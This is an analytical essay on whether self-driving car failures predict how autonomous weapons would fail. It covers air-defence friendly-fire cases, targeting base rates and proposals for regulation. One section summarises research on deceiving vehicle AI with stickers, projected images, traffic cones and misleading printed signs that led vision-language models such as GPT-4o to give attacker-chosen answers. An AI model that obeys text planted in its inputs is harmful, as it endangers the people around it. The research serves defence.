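Three weeks after the fatal Tempe crash, the physicist Sidney Perkowitz cited it and the Tesla crash in Mountain View in *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (Nautilus, 2018). He then turned to automated weapons, whose potential for harm he called "much more pressing". He imagined a machine that aims and fires better than any soldier but cannot decide whether the target is appropriate.

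Perkowitz did not explain why a car's mistakes should be evidence about a weapon. The reasoning could go like this:

1. Automated cars fail on unusual inputs.
2. They fail because of a weakness common to systems that learn from data.
3. War produces more unusual inputs than traffic does.
4. Autonomous weapons will depend on learned systems too.
5. So autonomous weapons will fail more often than cars do, or with worse results.

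The crashes support the first premise, though several cars also failed on ordinary things, such as a utility pole and a stopped school bus. Those failures make the cars look worse, but they support the second premise less strongly, because an engineer can give a pole too low a damage score, or let two priorities conflict, even in software that doesn't use machine learning.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. A weapon could meet ten times as many unexpected situations as a taxi and still do little harm if it held its fire each time. Whether it would hold its fire depends on its designers, its commanders and where they use it.

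### Cummings's case

Cummings develops the argument furthest in her February 2026 paper on weapons. Armed forces rarely disclose how their AI performs, so she uses cars as evidence because they are the closest safety-critical machines with a large public record. She concludes that AI in weapons will also make false detections, handle uncertainty badly, choose wrong plans and have faults that nobody discovers until it is in use. She expects these failures to matter more in war, because the stakes are higher and weapons move too fast for people to oversee them.

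She charts each use of AI by its safety-criticality (how badly a failure could hurt someone) and its non-determinism (how much the output can vary for the same input). A robot vacuum cleaner that wanders at random is non-deterministic but harmless. Weapons controlled by generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, are in the corner where both measures are highest, with self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft just below them.

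However, non-determinism is a poor measure of brittleness. An ordinary image classifier usually gives the same answer each time it processes the same image, but that answer may be wrong, and it may change if the image changes slightly. Uber's one-second braking delay was a fixed rule. A consistent error in a weapon could do more harm than a random one, because every copy of the weapon would make it.

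Cummings also concedes that the vast majority of AI in today's weapons is rule-based, meaning that people wrote its instructions. She gives no count or source, and military secrecy would make a count hard to get. If she is right, the fourth premise is mostly a forecast, and the failures of learned software in cars are weak evidence about most weapons now in service.

Rule-based weapons can still be brittle, as Uber's rule about bicycles was. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that automated systems do exactly what they are programmed to do, which makes them reliable in the conditions their programmers expected and liable to fail badly in others. On his account, brittleness is a problem for automation in general, so the argument could do without the second and fourth premises. But it would then be less specific, applying as much to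 a 1980s missile guidance system as to a neural network.

The forecast may soon come true. In April 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that autonomous weapons would be essential to everything American forces do, according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026). At a Council on Foreign Relations panel that summer, *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, the journalist Missy Ryan said that the US military was already using some of its new autonomous weapons in the Iran war. Her remark doesn't show that learned software chooses the weapons' targets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, reports that an AI system called Maven has sped up American targeting in Iran, but questions how soon the military can build AI into drones and other physical machines.

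### Old evidence about generative AI

Cummings warns most strongly about agentic AI, in which a generative model makes a plan and carries it out. She argues that such models invent facts, are bad at spatial reasoning, cannot do mathematics reliably, lack common sense about the physical world and cannot check whether they have completed a task correctly.

The technical studies she cites for this date from 2020 to 2024, and several of them tested GPT-4 or older models. Her claim about mathematics is the most outdated, since the leading models of 2026 solve problems far harder than GPT-4 could. Her figure of 53 per cent accuracy on spatial tasks comes from a 2023 paper on models' ability to generate pictures from text, which is a different skill from locating a vehicle in a camera image.

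The tests on Waymo's collection of rare driving scenes are more recent and closer to what a weapon would have to do. Vision-language models trained for driving planned paths that scored about as well as the path the recorded car took, so Cummings's claim that spatial planning is far beyond generative AI is too strong for 2026.

Her doubts about reliability hold up better, since a system with a good average score can still make rare, serious errors. She cites a 2024 paper that proposes having separate programs check a language model's plans. This could work well for a route that must avoid a no-fly zone, because a program can compare the route with the map. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether the man standing beside a lorry is a soldier.

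### The road and the battlefield

The third premise, that war produces more unusual inputs, is true of a ruined city but not of every place where armies fight. A machine that meets something unusual also gets more help in some places than in others.

| Feature | On the road | In war | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps made in advance | Detailed and fairly stable | Soon out of date on land; less needed at sea or in the air | Strengthens it on land, weakens it elsewhere |
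| Shared rules | Most people follow traffic law | Opponents try to be unpredictable | Strengthens it |
| Training data | Millions of miles of real driving | Few real attacks, changing equipment | Strengthens it |
| Remote help | Usually available | Enemies jam the links | Strengthens it |
| A safe way to stop | Depends on the place | Often possible by not firing | Weakens it, except in defence |
| Feedback and recall | Logs, public reports, fleet-wide repairs | Lost wreckage, secrecy | Strengthens it |
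| Cost of inaction | Usually delay | Sometimes death | Depends on the mission |

Shelling can change a street between missions, and enemy vehicles don't have to follow traffic laws. The law of war binds both sides, but it mainly restricts whom they attack and how, so it doesn't make their movements easy to predict. Unlike most road users, opponents also have reason to disguise themselves.

Armies have more trouble getting training data than taxi companies do. Waymo's cars record ordinary traffic every day, while an army may go years without firing at a real enemy tank and can't photograph the enemy's newest model from every side in snow and smoke. It can add data from exercises and simulated images, but those contain only what somebody thought to include.

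Remote assistance matters because the cars' record was built with a person usually available to help. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) reports her warning that patchy mobile networks can delay remote commands to cars, a problem the military had already encountered with drones. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, advises American forces to assume that jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons will disrupt their connections. A weapon designed to rely on human advice may therefore lose it in the most unusual conditions.

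Stopping safely is often easier for a weapon than for a car. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a US paper written for UN talks in Geneva, describes a Pentagon policy that a weapon should break off an attack, or seek human input before continuing, if it can't finish within the time its operators intended. The paper also recommends weapons that destroy or disable themselves. A self-destruct timer has an advantage over the fallbacks in cars because it works even when the software is wrong about everything around it. Cruise's pull-over failed because it relied on the same wrong information about its surroundings as the rest of the car.

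A weapon that holds its fire when uncertain still has to detect its own uncertainty, and a neural network can give a high-confidence output for something it has never encountered. Holding fire can also be dangerous, because a ship's crew may die if its air-defence system waits while a missile approaches.

The danger of waiting also affects how engineers and commanders set a weapon's threshold for attacking. Troops under fire may accept many false detections to avoid one miss, which is like setting a car to brake at the slightest sign of danger. But a needless attack is more likely to kill someone than needless braking is. The United States argues that robots could reduce the pressure to shoot early because soldiers can send them ahead and wait for better information. This is a good argument for using robots, though a remotely controlled robot would work equally well if its communications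 link held.

After two Waymo cars hit the towed pickup in Phoenix, the company updated the software on its whole fleet within about a month. The United States (2019) told the UN talks that autonomous technology could make incidents easier to investigate and help armies take corrective action. That is plausible for a drone that returns to base or transmits its camera images before it explodes, but a homing missile usually destroys its sensors on impact. NHTSA can also compel Waymo to hand over records, whereas people whom a foreign army attacks by mistake can't compel that army to do so.

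Slow correction makes weapons more dangerous, according to Scharre, who measures a system's damage potential by how much harm it could do between the start of a failure and the moment a person can intervene. That harm depends on how fast the system attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Suppose a faulty drone attacks every two minutes and its operator needs five minutes to notice and stop it. The drone makes three wrongful attacks, and 40 identical drones that encounter the same kind of misleading object make 120. A robotaxi fleet can also repeat an error, but a taxi usually stops after one collision.

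### Different tasks, narrower places

Defenders of autonomous weapons can object that driving and targeting are different tasks. A car that drove into floodwater is poor evidence about a missile, which never has to drive through water. Flying a drone is easier than driving a taxi, and many missiles already reach fixed targets without difficulty.

However, choosing a target can be much harder than avoiding an obstacle. A car can avoid a pedestrian without identifying the person as a nurse or a soldier, but the law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Cummings wrote in 2017 that recognising a particular truck carrying particular people is "multiple orders of magnitude" harder than telling a car from a bicycle. Vision software has improved a great deal since then, but a camera image may not show whether a man with a rifle is a guard, a hunter or a fighter who is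 about to surrender.

Even very accurate software can choose badly when other vehicles far outnumber its targets. Suppose a weapon searches an area containing 10 enemy tanks and 10,000 other vehicles. It recognises 95 per cent of the tanks and mistakes only one in a thousand of the other vehicles for a tank. On average it would attack 9.5 tanks and 10 other vehicles, so more than half its attacks would be mistakes. In a desert with the same 10 tanks and only 20 other vehicles, the same software would make about one mistake in every 50 searches.

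Where a weapon is used can therefore matter more than how good its software is. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected American ships since the 1970s. It can identify and attack incoming missiles by itself, using criteria its operators have set. A commander lets it fire freely only when fast, missile-like objects in the area are almost certainly hostile. Müller thinks a commander could similarly send a drone to a stretch of ocean that only the enemy's navy is likely to occupy. He concedes that recognising individual combatants will remain very difficult for some time, whereas recognising tanks or submarines is more feasible.

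These conditions are the military equivalent of an operational design domain. Where they hold, the weapon meets few things its designers didn't expect, so the third premise fails. Some advocates of restrictions accept this. According to *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, nobody is known to have called for a ban on automated ship defences.

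But such limits didn't always protect people from the cars. Uber's car was within its limits in Tempe, and Tesla's software let drivers use Autopilot outside them. Air defences have also killed the wrong people. The strength of the objection depends on whether commanders keep a weapon within its limits and whether those limits keep out the unexpected. For example, a fishing boat may enter waters that only the enemy's navy was using the day before.

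### A machine more careful than a soldier?

Soldiers make mistakes when they are frightened, tired or short of time, and some commit crimes. Autonomous weapons should therefore be compared with real soldiers rather than perfect ones, just as robotaxis should be compared with real drivers, some of whom look at their phones. Supporters of autonomous weapons use the cars' record in the opposite way from Cummings, arguing that if software can drive more safely than people, perhaps it can also fight more carefully.

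The United States made this comparison directly in a 2018 paper. It noted that autonomous technology could save lives by reducing car accidents, and asked governments to consider its "potential" to save lives in war too. The paper is dated 3 April, 16 days after Elaine Herzberg's death, and cites articles from technology websites and magazines as evidence of the civilian benefits. Waymo's later crash record is much better evidence for the claim about cars than the United States had then.

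In IEEE Spectrum, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons may eventually behave more ethically than human soldiers, even if they remain imperfect. He says a robot can take risks that a soldier might not take to protect a civilian, because it has no life to lose. Its designers can leave out emotions such as anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. He adds that it could record and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

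Part of this argument transfers well from cars to weapons. Robotaxis don't drink or text, which probably explains some of their advantage over human drivers. Similarly, an autonomous weapon wouldn't take revenge for a dead friend. But unlike a soldier, it can't refuse an unlawful order unless somebody has programmed it to recognise one. Müller lists this among the drawbacks of autonomous weapons, along with their limited judgement and common sense, though he concludes that the weapons would probably reduce suffering overall.

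Testing Arkin's prediction would still require error rates for soldiers and machines in comparable situations. Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because they had mileage and crash counts for both. Nobody publishes the equivalent figures for attacks, such as how often soldiers and machines faced similar choices and how often each chose wrongly. Even an excellent record in ordinary traffic doesn't show how the same software would perform in a ruined street with no connection to remote staff.

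Many of the examples in the US paper are about hitting targets accurately rather than choosing them. American aircraft flew hundreds of missions against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. That shows the value of guided bombs, but people chose the target. The paper also describes a bomb whose smaller munitions use sensors to find tanks. This is closer to an autonomous weapon, but the paper doesn't report how often the sensors pick the wrong vehicle.

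### Whose risk goes down

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that using autonomous weapons is permissible only if civilians face a lower risk of unjust death from an army that includes the weapons than from an all-human army, and if that risk is as low as technology allows. They don't try to settle whether the risk would in fact be lower, which they describe as a deep and difficult question.

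Simpson and Müller argue that fewer deaths overall would not be enough. In one example, 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy would cut the deaths to 11 but make the risk five times higher for a million people, which seems unfair to that million. Another would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for everybody else, so the benefits would be unequal but nobody would be worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like this second policy. The army that uses them would protect its own soldiers completely, and the other side's civilians would be somewhat safer.

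Brittleness makes this harder to achieve than an average suggests. A weapon might lower the average risk to civilians while raising it for those who look unlike the civilians in its training data, such as farmers whose machinery resembles a rocket launcher. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, those farmers could object that the army had made everyone else safer at their expense. Waymo's average crash rate likewise didn't show whether children near school buses were safer.

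The number of attacks also matters. If soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and wrongly kill a civilian in 2 per cent of them, 20 civilians die. A weapon with half that error rate would kill 30 if it made attacking so easy that the army carried out 3,000 attacks. Müller accepts that autonomous weapons could make military action easier to choose, at least until other countries have them too. Cheap robotaxis could similarly increase traffic, but that problem is milder because the extra trips usually serve people who want them, while civilians gain nothing from extra mistaken attacks.

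The alternative to an autonomous weapon could also be a soldier working with a machine. Scharre prefers to combine the speed and precision of automation with a person who approves each attack. Using AI to find civilians in hours of drone video, as the US paper proposes, would also help that person. If a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes than either does alone, outperforming the average soldier is not enough to justify removing the human. Such teams also fail, as when the Michigan agent gave a Waymo car the wrong answer.

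### Test ranges and certificates

Cummings's main remedy is to build physical ranges where armies can test AI weapons, because simulation may never reveal faults its programmers didn't imagine. Governments and companies could form partnerships to share the cost. She thinks the United Nations, NATO and interested countries should work out specific tests together, since the US government has cut its AI testing staff.

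The evidence from cars supports her criticism of simulation, but it also suggests that test ranges have limits. Uber had tested for jaywalkers on a closed course, but its software couldn't predict Herzberg's path. Many of the cars' faults appeared on public streets, where other people behaved in ways no test designer had arranged. A range is better than a simulation at revealing problems with real sensors in real dust, but testers still plan most of the surprises.

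A weapon could also need a lot of testing. By the rule of three, it would have to complete about 300 independent trials without a wrongful attack to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it attacks wrongly in fewer than 1 per cent of situations like those tested. Even a 1 per cent rate might be far too high in a city. As with the cars, new software could mean repeating many of the trials.

Cummings wants such tests to lead to what she calls meaningful human certification. She reasons that people should examine and approve a very fast weapon beforehand, because nobody can supervise it during an attack. Simpson and Müller similarly recommended an international agency to maintain technical standards for autonomous weapons, as an alternative to a ban, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. Müller writes that governments should set standards for these weapons as they do for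 autonomous cars.

That comparison is less reassuring than he intended. The United States still has no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. A certificate also covers only the version the examiners tested, and a later update can introduce new faults, as one did with Waymo's cars and school buses. In their memo for the Blavatnik School of Government, Simpson and Müller recognise an obstacle that cars don't face in the same form: everyone benefits if all armies use weapons that reduce the risk to civilians, but each country has little interest of its own in making sure its weapons comply. They propose enforcing the rules through the courts that try war crimes.

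### Limits and prohibitions

Restricting where a weapon operates is the remedy closest to what worked for the cars, at least for a while. Waymo kept its taxis off freeways when it couldn't make them respect closed lanes. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States suggests using software to confine weapons to a geographic area. Time limits help too, since an area is less likely to change in ten minutes than in ten days.

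Such limits can fail, as Waymo's did in Atlanta when the streets flooded before the official warning came. Software can easily enforce a boundary on a map, but an instruction to operate only where there are no civilians depends on somebody knowing where the civilians are. If refugees enter the area after launch, the weapon may still be inside its boundary but in conditions its commander didn't expect.

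The German security researcher Frank Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, argued for banning autonomous weapons before they spread. Human Rights Watch (2021), which also wants a new treaty, reported that most countries at UN talks that autumn supported a binding agreement, while a minority thought existing law was sufficient. In 2025, Australia, Canada, Japan and other states submitted draft articles that combined prohibitions with other rules, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In its 2018 paper, the United States opposed a ban and asked governments to encourage innovation instead.

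Cummings thinks banning AI in weapons is impractical because the same technology controls household devices and plans routes for airliners. This is a good reason not to ban the technology itself, but a treaty could prohibit a particular use of it, as chemical weapons treaties do for chemicals that industry also needs. She adds that some countries never joined the Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines, but Simpson and Müller, who also oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, cite the same treaty as evidence that countries can agree to give up a weapon. Cummings isn't against every prohibition, since her notes list her 2025 conference paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*.

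Self-driving car crashes support a partial ban on autonomous weapons better than a complete one. Some campaigners want to prohibit weapons that target people and treat those that attack only vehicles or missiles less strictly. That distinction roughly matches how hard the targets are to identify, since a missile heading for a ship is far easier to identify than a fighter in a crowd. Many people also believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, and crash records can't support or refute that belief.

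Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* favours a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Judging by the Tempe crash, such a duty would have to require more than a person's presence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that people who supervise fast weapons under pressure end up approving whatever the machine proposes. An operator who receives 80 proposed targets in an hour has 45 seconds to review each one and check whether anyone else is nearby.

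## What changes when someone tries to deceive the machine?

Almost nothing the cars misjudged in these crashes was meant to deceive them. The lorry drivers in Florida weren't trying to hide from a Tesla, and whoever towed a pickup backwards in Phoenix wasn't trying to fool a Waymo. In war, an opponent would look for sights that make a machine fail, then deliberately put them in front of it.

### Once in a million, or every time

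Suppose a robotaxi's software fails whenever it sees a certain object, which a car meets by chance once in a million encounters. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each with 100 encounters a day, fails about once every ten days. Now suppose someone discovers this flaw and puts the object beside a road that 500 of the cars pass once a day. In ten days the fleet fails 5,000 times instead of once, although nobody has changed the software.

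An attacker has to find a fault only once, because all the cars run the same software. If ten cars had unrelated faults, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, all ten would fail together about once in 10^60 tries. But if they share a fault, an attacker can make all ten fail by showing each one an object that triggers it.

A blind spot can be rare but still fairly easy to find. Someone with a copy of the software could run it on 10,000 simulated scenes a day. Even if they chose scenes at random, they would find a one-in-a-million failure after about 100 days on average. A search that builds on near misses can be much faster.

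Accidents can also reveal weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. *PaniCar* (2025) describes how flashing emergency lights in the dark can stop driver-assistance software from detecting the vehicle that carries them, and connects this weakness with 16 collisions between Teslas and emergency vehicles. The lights may not explain all 16, since radar software also tended to discount anything stationary. But the paper treats the weakness as a possible attack, because anyone who knows about it could cause the failure deliberately. *bAdvertisement* (2022) also starts from natural errors, in which a Tesla classified a Burger King sign as a stop sign and the moon as a yellow traffic light. The researchers then designed a printed advertisement that a Mobileye 630 PRO driver-assistance camera classified as a genuine traffic sign.

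### Traffic cones

In the summer of 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel found it could disable robotaxis in San Francisco by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. Taylor (2023) reports that the method worked on both Waymo and Cruise cars in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*. According to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), a car stayed still until someone removed the cone, and the group did this dozens of times in a few months.

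KQED reported that neither Waymo nor Cruise answered questions about why the cones worked. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist quoted in NorCal Public Media's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars*, said developers may be programming the cars to be overly cautious, which would let ordinary objects stop them even when it is safe to drive. His research used open-source data, not either company's software.

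The protesters exploited a safety response, not a perception error. A cone usually marks a hazard, so stopping for one is reasonable, but a driverless car has nobody to get out and remove it. If a car reliably stops for something, anyone who can put it in the car's way can stop the car.

Cones could still trap self-driving cars three years later. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) describes a man in Denver who boxes in Waymo cars with cones, throws eggs at them and leaves. A Waymo investigator counted about 30 incidents, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. The company put its losses at about $2,000, but prosecutors declined to charge him because he had caused no damage.

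Waymo may have good reason to put up with this. The same month the Denver story appeared, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways for entering closed lanes. A car that drove past cones more readily to escape a man with eggs might also drive past them into a road crew.

Coning is also a slow way to attack a fleet, because each car needs a cone and someone to place it. KQED reported that Waymo had about 100 cars on San Francisco's streets at any time and that Cruise ran 300 at night, so stopping them all would have taken about 400 cones. Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026) reports that the December 2025 power cut affected far more cars at once and forced Waymo to pause its service. An opponent who could cut the power could do the same deliberately.

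### Stickers and projections on commercial cars

Researchers have altered road signs to fool vision software since the 2010s, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first success against a commercial car's sign reader. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) used images instead of physical objects. A stop sign shown for an eighth of a second in a digital billboard advertisement made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of the road. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road made it brake.

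Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla chose to err on the side of caution, so the car reacted to the camera even when its other sensors found nothing. In the Florida crashes, by contrast, emergency braking required the camera and radar to agree. The researchers also deny that the problem is an ordinary bug, because nobody had trained the software to distinguish real objects from pictures of them. Their remedy is a set of four small neural networks that check a detected object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, it correctly identified 99.4 per cent of the cases it was meant to detect, with no false alarms.

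The best evidence on recent commercial cars comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, using stickers meant to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they used three published methods to design stickers meant to fool two publicly available detection models.

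The researchers tested six kinds of sticker on each sign. One car could read both signs and the others only one, which made 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker. They ran each combination three times, and in 28 of them the stickers never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attack methods.

The other two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, worked every time. These two matter more to an attacker than the average does, because an attacker who wanted to hide stop signs from that car could try all six stickers and keep one that worked. But three successes in three runs are a small sample, compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent.

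Wang and colleagues think many attacks failed because of the cars' memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign and its position until they had passed it, even when the researchers showed the sign for one second and then hid it for a minute. A sticker that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If it works 90 per cent of the time at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign throughout with probability

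0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

For a false sign, one detection is enough. If it fools the software only 10 per cent of the time at each moment, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

So a memory that makes real signs harder to hide also makes false signs easier to plant.

But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six stickers and the car that failed had it. The tests also took place at 5 mph in bright sunshine. A car at that speed takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from the starting point to the sign. At 25 mph it would take 4.5 seconds and have fewer chances to detect the sign, so the stickers might work better in normal traffic.

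Fooling one component often isn't enough to affect the whole car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70 per cent of the time but could fail to affect a complete driving system. But it also cites altered road surfaces that made lane-centring systems steer out of their lane before a driver could react.

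Very high success rates usually come from easier tests. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports a 100 per cent success rate for images that exploit perspective, but the tests were in a simulator, in daylight, with the car 7 to 8 metres away. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes real-world tests in which mirrors deceived lidar, but only at low speed, in clear, dry weather and with one family of sensors.

### Written instructions

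The newest driving models may be open to a simpler kind of deception. Vision-language models can read, which helps them with temporary road signs but also lets a stranger try to mislead them with written words. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested misleading signs on two such models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL. They used a search program to choose each sign's wording and colours, then tried the signs on images the program hadn't used. They also printed signs for a small robot car with another robot blocking its path. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

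| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing where to land | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone finding a police car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving decisions from images | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign beside the road | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

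GPT-4o was more vulnerable than InternVL, probably because it is better at reading text. InternVL's results make it look more vulnerable than it is, since it often gave the attacker's answer even with no sign present. In the driving task, the sign raised InternVL's rate of giving that answer by only 18 percentage points.

In one test with the robot car, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. In the police-car test, a false label led the model to identify a civilian car as the one the drone was meant to find. This test is closer to a weapon's task than anything in the crash files, because it required choosing one vehicle among several.

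These were research systems, not production cars, and they used models from 2024. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that vulnerability varies widely between models, so a sign that fools one may fail on another. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by 26 per cent on average.

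*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on image editing and household tasks. In the comparison of defences, undefended GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7 per cent of the helpful warnings. A car that behaved like this would be hard to trick with a false sign, but it might also ignore a real warning that a bridge was out.

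Chang and colleagues got much better results by dividing the work. One model reads any text in the scene, another judges whether to trust it, and the system plans only after that. This way, GPT-5 followed 97 per cent of the helpful warnings and still none of the misleading text. The result is promising, but Chang and colleagues were testing their own defence, and a determined opponent would write signs to fool the second model as well.

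### From traffic to war

Crash records contain almost no hostile inputs, so they can't show how often deception would work. Let *p* be the chance of failure in an ordinary encounter, *h* the share of encounters that an opponent controls, and *s* the chance that a deception succeeds. The overall failure rate is

(1 − *h*) × *p* + *h* × *s*.

Suppose *p* is one in a million and *h*, the share of encounters an opponent controls, is 1 per cent. If *s*, the share of deceptions that work, is 6.67 per cent, as it was for the stickers on commercial cars, the overall failure rate rises to about 668 in a million. Taxi companies can drive enough miles to estimate *p*, but *h* is close to zero on public roads, so they would learn little about *s* even from billions of miles.

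The possibility of deception seriously weakens any argument that a good road record shows a weapon would be safe. But weapons wouldn't necessarily do worse than soldiers, because armies have long fooled people too, with camouflage and dummy tanks. A fair comparison would expose both to the same deception, and military tests against people trying to evade detection come closer to that than any crash record.

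Military designers also have more reason to prepare for deception. Waymo can tolerate a loss of $2,000 in Denver, but one successful trick could lead an army to lose a vehicle or kill the wrong people. Carmakers have some defences. *Navigating Threats* (2024) explains that newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and mark them, which makes false echoes harder to insert, although some attacks that erase real objects still work. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners, only 27 per cent said they tested sensors. The most common defences were combining several sensors and checking for anomalies, at 85 per cent each, while 30 per cent trained their software on deceptive examples.

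A military could require a camera, a heat sensor and a radar to agree before a weapon attacks. An opponent would then have to fool all three to create a false target, but only one to hide a real target. This would help protect civilians from mistaken attacks, but it would endanger a ship's crew under missile attack, because the ship's weapons would not fire at a missile that one sensor missed.

Keeping a model secret also makes it harder to fool. When Chang and colleagues had full access to a model, they could alter images, in ways meant to be hard to see, so that it followed misleading instructions 94 per cent of the time. On two other models, the altered images worked less often, at most 14 per cent of the time on InternVL and about 1 per cent on GPT-4o. Such precise changes would be difficult to make to a real scene, but the gap shows how much an opponent could gain by recovering an unexploded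 drone and copying its software. Every other drone with that software would then be easier to fool. An army could limit the damage by using several different models, though it would have to test and repair each one separately.

Defences also take time to develop. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes software that removes the false lidar points created by mirrors, reportedly the first to do so without extra hardware. It appeared 14 months after *Seeing is Deceiving*. During such a delay, few people are likely to exploit the weakness on the road, but an enemy in war would have every reason to.

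## Have military autonomous systems failed in the same ways?

The US Army has relied on highly automated air defences for decades, and the Pentagon has used machine learning to identify objects in drone video since 2017. Both kinds of system have made errors similar to those of self-driving cars. They have misclassified friendly aircraft and lost accuracy in unfamiliar surroundings, and people have approved their mistakes. But the best-documented deaths involved software with hand-coded rules, and most of the known failures of machine-learning software happened in trials or in systems whose results a person was supposed to check.

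### Friendly jets taken for missiles

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry, which had the jet's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from witnesses in both countries.

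The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, and a jet starting its descent towards an airfield met those criteria. The battery also sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because a power supply had failed without setting off a warning in the cockpit.

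The crew had about a minute to decide. They had little information about other traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the jet's path changed. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's car needed to slow down before its software had settled on a label. But waiting would have been dangerous for the Patriot crew if the object had been a missile.

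A jet returning to its own base is a familiar sight in war. Like Uber's rule that bicycles travel along the lane, the criteria were written by hand and failed on something ordinary.

That same spring, a Patriot battery's software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the battery shot it down, killing the pilot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which found that the operator approved the system's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Unlike Rafaela Vasquez, who wasn't watching the road in Tempe, this operator did respond to the machine, but he didn't check its recommendation himself.

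The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none of the missiles did any damage. But the batteries also wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so that was about one shootdown for every 20,000 flights. If we count the two aircraft with the nine missiles, though, two of the 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly.

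The Army had designed its procedures for heavy missile attacks, in which a much larger share of the fast objects on the radar would have been hostile than over Iraq in 2003. Müller's defence of automated ship guns also depends on a large share of such objects being hostile.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, blames the way the Patriot was developed, arguing that Army users and the contractors who wrote the software were badly out of touch with each other. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. But according to Brookings, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the Army study the shootdowns, saw the same weakness in human supervisors as the Tempe investigators did.

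The Army has since changed how it uses the Patriot. By 2020, according to Brookings, its manual let crews engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Crews still typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. But in 2003 the software had misidentified both of the jets it helped to shoot down as missiles of these types, so the new rule would protect a friendly jet only if the software first recognised it as an aircraft.

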